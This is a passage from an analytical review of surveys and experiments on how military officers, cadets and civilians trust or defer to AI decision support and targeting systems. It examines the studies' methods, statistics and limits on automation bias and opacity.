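- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- the precision
- the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- the regulation that applied
- the other country that had adopted the technology

This is a conjoint design, in which a computer picks the level of every attribute at random. High-precision and low-precision scenarios therefore have, on average, the same mix of casualties, purposes and other attributes, so any difference in average trust between the two groups estimates the effect of precision alone.

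The article for the Modern War Institute puts the sample at nearly 100 officers, who gave more than 800 ratings. Nine ratings from one officer provide less information than one rating from each of nine officers, and Lushenko allowed for this in his margins of error, which are mostly about 0.03 either way. He also showed officers one scenario twice, before and after the other nine, and their two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. The officers were a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach, and do not represent the US armed forces as a whole.

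The table gives the main averages that Lushenko reports. The last column converts them back to the original five-point scale.

| Attribute | Level | Mean trust (0 to 1) | Mean trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Maximum | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| Precision | Substantial | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| Precision | Moderate | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Autonomy | Mixed, with some human control | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Autonomy | Full | 0.59 | 3.4 |
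| Purpose | Intelligence collection | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Purpose | Protection | 0.66 | 3.6 |
| Civilian casualties | Highest number | 0.47 | 2.9 |
| Soldiers saved | Lowest number | 0.58 | 3.3 |
| Contribution to mission | High | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| Regulation | International | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| Regulation | US | 0.66 | 3.6 |

One step on the five-point scale equals 0.25 on the converted scale. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, less than half a step. Going from the lowest to the highest number of civilian casualties lowered it by 0.31, more than a full step. Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, but the size of an effect partly reflects the range of levels the survey offered. Casualties ranged from almost none to a massacre, while even the least precise system had "moderate" precision. If some scenarios had described a system that was wrong half the time, precision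 might have had a much larger effect.

The officers wanted some human control, but they trusted manually operated systems less than mixed ones. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with mixed control, and lowered it further when the system was used for strikes. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. That would still allow almost one error in 20, far above the US Army's rough mark for a "frequent" hazard.

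Many officers weighed civilian deaths against soldiers' lives. One would accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many US soldiers. The legal rule of proportionality sets no such fixed ratio. On average, officers' trust in the technology fell when civilian deaths exceeded about 20, however much it contributed to the mission.

International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Average trust was almost identical under international and US regulation, and the difference is not statistically significant, although Lushenko stresses international regulation. The results suggest that officers wanted someone to set rules, but there is little evidence that they cared who did, although some wrote in comments that international oversight was important to them.

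Officers trusted ground, air and space systems about equally, and their trust did not clearly depend on which other country used the technology, even if it was China or Russia. Some of the smaller effects are doubtful. Lushenko counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10 per cent of the time, but many researchers use a 5 per cent threshold. The effect of using AI for protection instead of strikes meets only the 10 per cent threshold, as does the finding that officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted it more.

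### Why the experiment does not measure the effect of opacity

The nine attributes did not include opacity. The scenarios did not vary whether an officer could trace an output to its source, get an explanation or learn how the technology worked, so the experiment cannot show whether opacity lowers trust, or by how much.

The survey also gave officers information that opacity tends to hide. Each scenario stated how precise the technology was and how many civilians died. A commander planning a real operation has only an estimate of precision, perhaps from tests in other terrain, and learns the number of civilian deaths afterwards, if ever. The officers' ratings are therefore closer to judgments of known results than to risk assessments. Lushenko argues that the random combinations of details, some of them odd, resemble the uncertainty of military planning, which the "black box" nature of AI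 makes worse. But being puzzled by a scenario in which a communications relay somehow causes civilian casualties is different from doubting a machine's output.

Adding a tenth attribute to the scenarios could fill this gap. Half the scenarios might say that users can open the source records behind each output, and the other half might say that users see only a score. If access to the records raised trust by 0.11, officers would value it about as much as an increase from moderate to maximum precision. They might also value access only when precision was low, which would fit Wood's view that users mostly need to know when a system works.

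It is also not entirely clear what the officers were rating. The 2026 article presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, the "war room" of its title, whereas the earlier article for the Modern War Institute presents the same survey as evidence about working with AI on the battlefield. The scenario describes army forces using a new technology in a war and does not mention advice to leaders. Lushenko thinks officers' views probably carry over from one level to another, and suggests that anyone who disagrees could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. The scenarios most relevant to a DSS are probably those about intelligence collection, which had one of the highest averages.

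*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), the Brookings Institution's version of the same article, concludes that service members "question the merits" of teaming with machines. Yet nearly all the averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so "conditional trust" seems a better description. An average can also hide disagreement. A mean of 0.65 could come from a group in which nearly everyone trusts the technology a little, or from one in which 65 per cent trust it strongly and 35 per cent distrust it strongly. In the second group, whether a unit used a system could depend on who was on duty.

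### Officers who support what they do not trust

A separate experiment at the same two colleges, also in October 2023, measured support as well as trust. Lushenko (2023) describes it in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. Four groups of officers each read about AI used in either tactical or strategic decisions and overseen by either humans or machines. A fifth group read a scenario that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight.

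Trust was lowest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, 18.8 per cent below the fifth group. It was 10.5 per cent below that group for strategic decisions under human oversight. This category includes algorithms that forecast threats and compare strategies for human leaders, so it is the closest of the four to a DSS. When Lushenko estimated the average effect of each scenario on the probability of trust, only machine oversight of strategic decisions had a statistically significant effect.

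Support, unlike trust, was highest for tactical decisions under machine oversight, which Lushenko calls "minotaur warfare". Officers supported this use significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko thinks they expected it to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, which senior leaders consider essential against a strong enemy. He also suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their own preferences.

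This gap is a practical problem for a headquarters. If officers endorse a targeting system because the enemy will have one too, their endorsement is weak evidence of how they will treat its output during operations. Some may check every output, while others may approve them all because they believe their superiors have already decided to rely on the system. A survey that measured only support would miss both groups' doubts.

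Officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to follow also tended to trust the technology more. This correlation is compatible with the conjoint experiment, where the identity of other users made no difference. The experiment tested whether adding a fact to a scenario changes an officer's rating, whereas the correlation comes from comparing officers who hold different beliefs, and those who worry about an arms race may already have been keener on AI.

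Officers with more education trusted AI less. Lushenko takes this to mean that greater or more specialised knowledge leads officers to question what AI can do. However, he did not test how well they understood any particular system, and an officer could become more sceptical while studying for a master's degree in history, for example, without learning anything about machine learning.

### Cadets compared with their future commanders

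Cadets trusted the technology more than senior officers did. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers, and collected more than 4,000 ratings. According to the article for the Modern War Institute, the cadets were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate systems, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission.

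A less accurate system here is one that produces more false positives, such as misidentified targets. Cadets who accept these errors for the sake of the mission may be making a deliberate trade-off, as commanders sometimes must, or they may never have had to consider what a misidentified target looks like on the ground. The survey doesn't show which. The younger respondents in these samples were also less experienced, so the survey can't separate the effect of growing up with digital technology from that of not yet having commanded anyone. Lushenko cites other research in which members of Generation Z were sceptical of AI. Among the senior officers, he found limited differences between ranks, which he attributes to a strong shared professional culture.

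*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examined the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. According to Lushenko's later summary, the study supports the view that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely, and care whether the use of AI complies with domestic and international law.

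That summary refers to "servicemembers", but the participants were cadets. Their answers are useful evidence about the attitudes new officers start with, and weaker evidence about commanders, who have learned from experience how intelligence reports go wrong.

### What Finnish officers want from an AI-made picture

The Finnish surveys deal more directly with decision support. Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. They received 134 replies, from 69 per cent of those invited. The respondents came from all branches of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard, and had typically served for ten to fifteen years. They rated six statements on a five-point scale, and about two thirds also explained their answers in writing.

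One statement was "I could directly rely on the common operational picture generated by an AI system". A common operational picture is a shared display of where friendly and enemy forces are and what they are doing, so an error in it can affect every decision a headquarters makes. Many officers said they could trust such a picture if the system had undergone enough testing, had proved reliable in practice and had an operating logic they could understand. Some expected AI to make fewer mistakes and combine far more data than one person could. Others did not trust it yet but thought they might later. Many wanted a human to interpret the picture even if AI had generated it.

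The third condition in these answers, that officers can understand how the system works, concerns opacity, but the answers do not show how much it matters. An officer who lists testing, proven reliability and understandable logic has not said whether she would use a system that met only the first two, which is the usual choice with machine learning. It is also unclear whether "understandable" meant knowing which sensors feed the map or knowing why the model has marked a convoy as hostile.

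Officers in the survey were told to assume that there were no legal obstacles and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution. This kept legal objections from obscuring their other opinions, but it also removed one of the main reasons to worry about an unclear calculation. Officers who had to settle the legal questions themselves might well have been more cautious.

A second statement proposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Opposition had grown markedly by autumn 2025, when most officers thought the armed forces should use AI as widely as possible. They argued that limits would only help the adversary. The two surveys probably reached different classes, so the shift may partly reflect who was on the course. The arguments also concern whether Finland should use AI, which is closer to what Lushenko calls support than to trust. An officer could believe that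 Finland needs AI software because Russia has it and still doubt what it displays.

Officers focused mainly on responsibility when responding to another statement, that AI could independently manage limited military operations, including giving orders to soldiers. Many insisted that humans must make any decision that affects lives. A few thought AI could issue the order as well as a human when the situation leaves practically no alternative. Another suggestion was to let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to people.

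The most direct evidence about risk comes from officers' responses to a proposal to refrain from cyber operations whose consequences were not precisely known. The proposal did not mention AI. Some officers replied that commanders never know the precise consequences of artillery fire either, and that existing procedures for identifying targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing risk were sufficient. They would accept more uncertainty when defending the state's existence than in an offensive. If they reasoned the same way about a DSS, they would treat an unclear calculation as one more uncertainty to weigh. That is reasonable when someone can estimate the likelihood of harm, which is easier for artillery than for a newly updated model.

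### A British study of a different subject

Evidence from Britain is limited. Lushenko cites a study of officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College as a sign that senior British officers judge AI by largely the same factors as Americans. But that study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), examined human augmentation, the use of science or technology to raise a person's physical or mental performance above normal. The researchers ran nine focus groups and a web survey of serving military personnel, with 43 participants, and asked how important and appropriate nine ethical principles were.

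The principles include transparency and accountability, continuing review, and international law, which partly overlap with what the American officers valued. But someone who wants transparency about a drug that keeps soldiers awake wants to know what it will do to their bodies. We cannot tell from that answer how they would treat a targeting recommendation that nobody can explain.

### Comparing the reasons for trust

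The evidence is strongest that accuracy, human control and regulation affect trust, because the conjoint experiment varied each one separately and trust changed. The experiment included fewer than 100 American officers, but its results are consistent with the Finnish officers' wish for tested systems and human involvement. The two groups may have meant different things by involvement, which matters because a person who can stop a machine may still be unable to tell when its picture is wrong. The American scenarios distinguished degrees of machine autonomy, while the Finns who commented on the operational picture wanted someone to interpret it.

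The evidence that familiarity and explanation increase trust is weaker. Finnish officers mention both in their comments when explaining their answers, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone may sincerely say that an explanation would reassure her and then ignore it. Turunen and Keinonen write that Finnish, American and Australian studies all found more trust among officers who understand how a system works. But the American source they cite, Lushenko's 2023 article, reports an experiment that varied the level of decision and the type of oversight, not understanding. The Australian study was a 2019 survey of cadets about autonomous weapons.

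These results are also not good evidence of differences in national character. The American officers rated a fictional technology in a war against a peer, while the Finns, who were taking a course in a country that borders Russia, agreed or disagreed with general statements. The different questions alone could explain much of the difference in the answers. A fair comparison would put the same scenarios to officers of similar rank in both countries.

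### From a rating to a decision

It makes sense for officers to trust a system more when it is more precise, but a survey cannot show whether their trust is calibrated when the technology does not yet exist, because there is no actual performance to compare their ratings with.

A rating also does not show reliance. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology that one expects to perform reliably, but the officers he surveyed did not have to decide whether to use one. They chose a rating on a five-point scale, with no consequences for them if they were wrong. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. To identify attentive answers, he set limits of one and ten minutes for completing the survey, so even a slow respondent had barely a minute for each scenario. Some real approvals may take less time, but the survey had no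 real building on the screen or troops asking for support over the radio.

Officers' answers may also depend on who will hear them. Lushenko notes that leaders set the culture in a military unit, so subordinates may adopt AI, or appear to trust it, because their superiors expect them to. He removed identifying details from the answers, and asking about many attributes at once makes it harder for officers to guess which answer is wanted. Neither precaution reduces the pressure on officers when they return to a headquarters where the general has championed the software.

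The American surveys ran in October and November 2023. Many of those officers may since have used AI tools at work or read about their use in war, and trust that starts high can fall when people see a system make mistakes. The American and Finnish surveys also both sampled officers in military education, who had time to reflect on AI. Officers in a busy targeting cell might answer differently, as might officers in the many non-Western armed forces that buy such systems from abroad.

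A stronger design would link what officers say with what they do. Researchers could record officers' trust before an exercise, give them a decision support system whose errors the researchers know, and compare the ratings with the recommendations each officer accepted. If officers who rated their trust at 2 accepted as many wrong recommendations as those who rated it at 4, the survey question would poorly predict automation bias. Some researchers have begun to test choices directly, including Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), who studied West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?*

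## Experiments on accepting or rejecting a machine's advice

Unlike surveys, experiments can measure reliance, because researchers can record what people decide before and after a machine advises them and know which advice was wrong.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 in a compulsory international relations course at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the experiment for a little course credit. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, five easier and five harder, with seven or ten seconds for each.

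In eight of the nine conditions, the cadet gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. Half of the recommendations were right and half were wrong, at random. A single sentence described the source either as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or as still in testing and training. In the ninth condition, the cadet saw no recommendation and the first answer stood.

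Neither the AI nor the analyst gave reasons, so both were equally opaque. Cadets knew only whether a source was the AI or the analyst and how far its testing had gone.

Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers after advice from a well-tested source, and 4.6 per cent after advice from a source still in testing. Each rate is based on roughly 1,040 answers and combines AI and human sources, right and wrong advice, and easier and harder rounds. Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI (6.5 per cent) as after advice from a human (6.1 per cent).

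One sentence saying that a source was well tested, with no explanation of how it calculated its advice, almost doubled the rate at which cadets changed their answers. This fits Wood's view that operators mostly need to know when a system works, not why. The cadets were sensible to give a tested source more weight, but the "well-tested" sources in the experiment were wrong just as often as the others. Headquarters staff might respond the same way to a supplier's unfounded claim of extensive testing.

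### What the percentages count

The paper's percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators. In the text, cadets changed 6.5 per cent of their answers overall, compared with 11.6 per cent for a group of 702 civilians of similar age and education. In the summary tables, cadets changed 14 per cent of 2,072 answers and civilians changed 23 per cent of 6,254. The paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures, but in both, cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than civilians.

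Participants had no reason to switch most of these answers. Whether the advice was right was random, so it contradicted about half of all first answers, however accurate those were. If participants rarely abandoned an answer that the advice supported, cadets switched in about 13 or 28 per cent of disagreements and civilians in about 23 or 46 per cent, depending on which set of figures is right.

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have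 had AI advice, right or wrong, which is close to 516. In a separate analysis that covered only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, so cadets made this error less than half as often in both analyses.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. The paper counts it in 229 of the cadets' 516 rounds (44.4 per cent) and 718 of the civilians' 1,592 (45.1 per cent), and concludes that people were far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. But if the AI was right in about half of the cadets' rounds, the cadets would have rejected correct advice in 229 of about 258 cases, or almost nine times in ten. The researchers probably counted advice as followed only when people switched their answer to match it. The count would then include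 people who had not rejected the advice because their first answer was already correct, such as a cadet who answered "enemy", read the advice "enemy" and kept the same answer.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cadets seldom followed wrong advice, but it provides little evidence of how often they would dismiss a correct warning. Such dismissals matter too, since Kahn and colleagues attribute the loss of an Iranian airliner in 1988 to the USS Vincennes crew's rejection of a correct identification.

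### Comparing cadets with civilians

In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A civilian who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a source that might be more accurate, so some of the civilians' switching may have been reasonable. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

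The researchers also collected the civilians' answers in 2022, three years before the cadets', and AI chatbots came into everyday use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI had probably not grown much, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater knowledge of AI came from the extra years of exposure. The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57 per cent of them were women, compared with 28 per cent of the cadets.

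The paper suggests that military education, including teaching about AI, made the cadets more careful. Its analysis gives this little support, because participants' scores for AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Their scores for trust in AI did not predict it either. On a scale from 0 to 1, cadets' trust averaged 0.61 and civilians' 0.59, so from these scores alone one would expect slightly more automation bias among the cadets.

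The experiment did not train the cadets or compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so it did not test the suggestion in the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were about 22 years old on average and were not yet officers. They judged one aircraft at a time, while a commander has to weigh a recommendation against the mission, the risk to civilians and the advice of a staff.

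### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which sampled 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to follow a curve as knowledge of it increased. People who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would overestimate both their own understanding and the machine, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident.

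The results broadly matched this curve. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with somewhat more showed automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the described competence of the adviser also affected the results. People in this full sample switched significantly more often when the adviser was well tested, unlike the young, university-educated civilians in the later comparison.

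If the same curve applies to soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them more likely to follow wrong advice than no course. That would be a serious problem for an armed force that gives each operator two days of training on a new system. But the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned. The expert end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly, a much smaller share than the 33 of 236 cadets who later did so. In the West Point study, background in AI did not predict errors, but that analysis tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve.

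Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect soldiers to identify aircraft differently. But the cadets turned out to be better at the task and less easily swayed. Experiments with civilians may therefore overstate how readily soldiers follow a machine's advice, at least when they can check it.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Civilians deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which simulated drone strikes. The first experiment had 135 undergraduates, and the second had 423 American adults, who took part online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, which they had to recall. A robot agreed or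 disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot's advice was random. It introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decisions were theirs. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so that refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

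When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. In the first experiment, participants' initial answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Their decisions about the missile went against their first identification in 61.9 per cent of disagreements in the first experiment and 66.7 per cent in the second.

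Whether these reversals were foolish depends on what participants believed about the robot. Participants were right 72 per cent of the time, so random advice that contradicted them was right only 28 per cent of the time, and they would have done better to ignore it. But a participant who thought the robot was right 80 per cent of the time, and made its mistakes independently of hers, would put its chance of being right in a disagreement at about 61 per cent, so switching would make sense. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale), and those who thought it more intelligent were more likely to give way.

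The mistake was therefore largely a false belief about the robot's reliability. Participants could not correct it because they never learned which answers had been right, and the photograph no longer showed the symbol they were trying to remember. Users of an opaque targeting system are in a similar position if they cannot see the source of a nomination and nobody tells them afterwards what was at the target.

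Participants were also less willing to change an identification from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign of reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. The result suggests that people accept bad advice to hold fire more easily than bad advice to shoot. That gives civilians some protection, but it could also lead a gunner to ignore a real attacker whom the software has labelled harmless.

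These results do not show that soldiers would reverse two thirds of their decisions. Few participants are likely to have had any relevant training, and the researchers state that their memory task, which they made hard enough to leave people unsure, was not meant to reproduce military target identification. The robot added some social pressure by repeating its disagreement before the missile decision, but this cannot have been the main cause of the reversals, because participants changed 65.1 per cent of the answers disputed by a plain machine that gave its advice in a text box, compared with 67.9 per cent of those disputed by a talking humanoid.

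### AI labels and the decision to shoot

Australian trainee officers behaved very differently when they could see the person they might shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote weapon and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. They could click a mouse to fire, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

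A stranger approached with a rifle or gun in some clips and with a camera or phone in others. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated a vision model's output, and others had none. The labels could be right or wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict.

Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on how often trainees decided correctly. The object in the stranger's hands mattered much more. In one series of clips, trainees were far more likely to shoot a stranger holding a camera than to fail to shoot one holding a rifle. These mistakes left plenty of room for accurate labels to improve decisions, but the researchers detected no improvement.

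The experiment found no significant effect of the labels, but it could have missed a modest one because it produced at most 972 decisions, split between two series of clips and two image resolutions. The researchers also did not ask trainees for a first answer before showing them the labels, so it is unclear whether trainees considered the labels and rejected them or hardly looked at them.

Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and think this warning may have led some to ignore the labels. This can only be part of the explanation, since Holbrook's participants heard a similar warning and deferred anyway. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves, which fits both experiments better. The trainees had the stranger in front of them while they decided, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on an uncertain memory.

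The result also bears on a dispute about responsibility. Some ethicists expect such tools to reduce mistakes in the confusion of battle. Others fear "moral buffering", in which soldiers take less care and defer to a machine because they can share the blame with it. Both sides assume that soldiers will pay attention to the machine's output. These trainees may not have done so, although nobody would have held them responsible for a bad shot.

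### Advice without a right answer

Many command decisions have no answer that a researcher can mark as correct, unlike identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied such a decision in *Robots in the moral loop*. Their participants were 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in command-and-control exercises, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would result in about 6 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians about 4 million.

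After the cadets first chose, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the rate was nearly the same with a robot adviser (48.8 per cent) as with a human one (47.6 per cent). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About two thirds of all the cadets ended with their original choice. Almost a third ended up more protective of civilians than at the start, and one ended up less protective.

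Some cadets with a robot adviser wrote that they distrusted it on moral questions. One answered, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But as a group they changed their answers about as often as those with a human adviser. With so few participants, the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The experiment had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because someone asked them to reconsider.

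For a headquarters, the order of the recommendations may matter more than who made them. The second recommendation contained no new facts about the war, but it drew attention to a different value. A planning system that always shows total casualties first and civilian casualties on a later screen could therefore influence a commander without giving her false information. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values at the same time.

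People may also trust a machine more because it makes the choice they would have made. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested this in a pilot study with 263 civilians without medical training. The study was part of a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on whether people delegate more readily to an AI that resembles a particular human decision-maker. Participants chose which casualties to treat first in written scenarios. They then read what an artificial decision-maker had done in similar cases and rated their trust in it.

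The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the machine had made the same choice as the participant. The effect was clear but not large, because agreement explained only a few per cent of the variation in trust. Participants who received no explanation had lower odds of a high rating than those who could open one with a button (0.64 times as great), but this could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.10). The abstract reports that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the machine, but the paper's statistical tests do not support this, because the differences were well within what chance would produce.

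Smith and colleagues measured trust, not reliance, so nobody had to hand over a decision. The effect of agreement is still a reason for caution, because a commander who wrongly believes that the enemy is about to withdraw may trust a system more when it makes the same prediction. If engineers deliberately matched the system to her way of deciding, it would agree with her more often, including when she was wrong.

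### What leads people to accept or reject advice

The five studies that report choices or trust in detail used different tasks and measures, so their percentages do not form a ranking.

| Study | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets, 702 civilians | Identify visible aircraft in seconds | Followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% (cadets) and 9.0% (civilians) of easier rounds with AI |
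| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students, 423 online adults | Recall whether a site held enemies | Reversed 58.3% and 67.3% of identifications when a robot disagreed |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or spare a visible person | Labels had no significant effect |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | Divide deaths between soldiers and civilians | 48.4% changed their answer after the first advice |
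| Smith and colleagues | 263 civilians | Rate an artificial decision-maker in triage | Odds of higher trust 1.87 times as great after agreement |

The differences between the studies fit the idea that people resist a machine's advice when they can check the evidence themselves. Cadets with an aircraft and a guide in front of them seldom followed wrong advice, and the Australian trainees seemed to decide by what they saw. People deferred much more when they had to rely on memory or when no answer was correct. Military status could also explain part of the difference, because the most deferential participants in the identification tasks were civilians. But nearly half of the American cadets in the moral dilemma changed their answer, so military training does not make people resistant to every kind of advice.

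People also tend to defer more when they are less confident in their first answer. In Holbrook's first experiment, participants who stuck to their answer after the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, and those who gave way at about 49. Deference does not seem to require time pressure, since these participants could take as long as they liked to answer. A tired analyst with a poor image may therefore defer even without a deadline, because she is unsure of what she sees.

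Beliefs about an adviser also affect whether people accept its advice. In these experiments, the beliefs came from a sentence about testing or an impression of intelligence, and neither was connected with how often the adviser was right. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to the cadets in either American study. This is some evidence against the idea that soldiers are especially averse to algorithms, although officers in surveys often express reservations about algorithms.

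The effect of opacity should therefore depend on the task. A gunner who can see a rifle may not care how the software reached its label. But an officer who receives only a name and a score has nothing to compare them with, so her decision will depend more on what she has heard about the system and how sure she feels. None of the experiments compared the same advice with and without access to its source, so this is an inference from tasks that also differed in other ways.

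Most of these participants also had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that giving people time to deliberate before the machine advises them, or having it advise them only on request, might reduce overtrust. In many targeting systems, however, the software nominates a target before any analyst has formed an opinion about it, so an officer who reviews the list has no first answer to defend.

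## Experiments on giving users more explanation

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran an experiment with Israeli military personnel. They tested whether people approve strikes more readily based on intelligence from a human or from a machine, and whether more information changes the answer.

### A replica of a targeting system

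The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting decision support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants in total. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* outlines the plan for participants to assess, in simulated scenarios, intelligence about targets from either AI or human analysts. Participants might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer the analysts because of AI's limitations and gaps in accountability.

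Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily on a human officer's intelligence than on the DSS's, especially when the expected civilian harm was high, and that this gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in full in *AI for Military Support*, the extra features reduced algorithm aversion, which is a slightly weaker claim. Neither account gives approval rates, so it is unclear how large the gap was, or whether it closed completely or only became too small to detect.

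Participants may have trusted the machine just as much in the scenarios with high civilian harm, even though the gap was wider there. Suppose an officer thinks human analysts are right 90 per cent of the time and the DSS 80 per cent. If two bystanders are at risk, she wants to be at least 70 per cent sure before she approves a strike, so she would act on either source. If ten are at risk, she wants to be at least 85 per cent sure, so she would act only on the human analysts' assessment. Her opinion of the DSS is the same in both cases, but it affects her decision only when ten people are at risk.

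Her preference would also be reasonable if the human analysts were more accurate. It would count as algorithm aversion only if the DSS's advice was at least as good as theirs. In a simulated scenario, that depends on what the researchers told participants about each source. If the researchers said nothing about accuracy, participants had to rely on what they already believed about officers and software.

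This result differs from that of Kahn and colleagues' experiment at West Point, where cadets changed their answers about as often on an AI's advice as on a human's. The cadets were only identifying aircraft, while the Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve an attack that would kill people, sometimes including many civilians. A preference for human advice may become visible in decisions of that kind.

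### Showing the inputs, not the calculation

The abstract calls the added features "explainable AI", while Shereshevsky describes them as more detailed information. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the scenarios in the second experiment included three points of source data. If so, participants saw some of the inputs to the recommendation but not how the system combined them.

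Seeing a system's inputs can be more useful to a commander than an explanation of how it calculated its output. If the screen shows an intercepted radio message and its date, she can ask whether the message is recent, whether anyone has confirmed it and whether the people in the building could have sent it. She doesn't need to understand machine learning to do this, and Wood's objections to explanations hardly apply.

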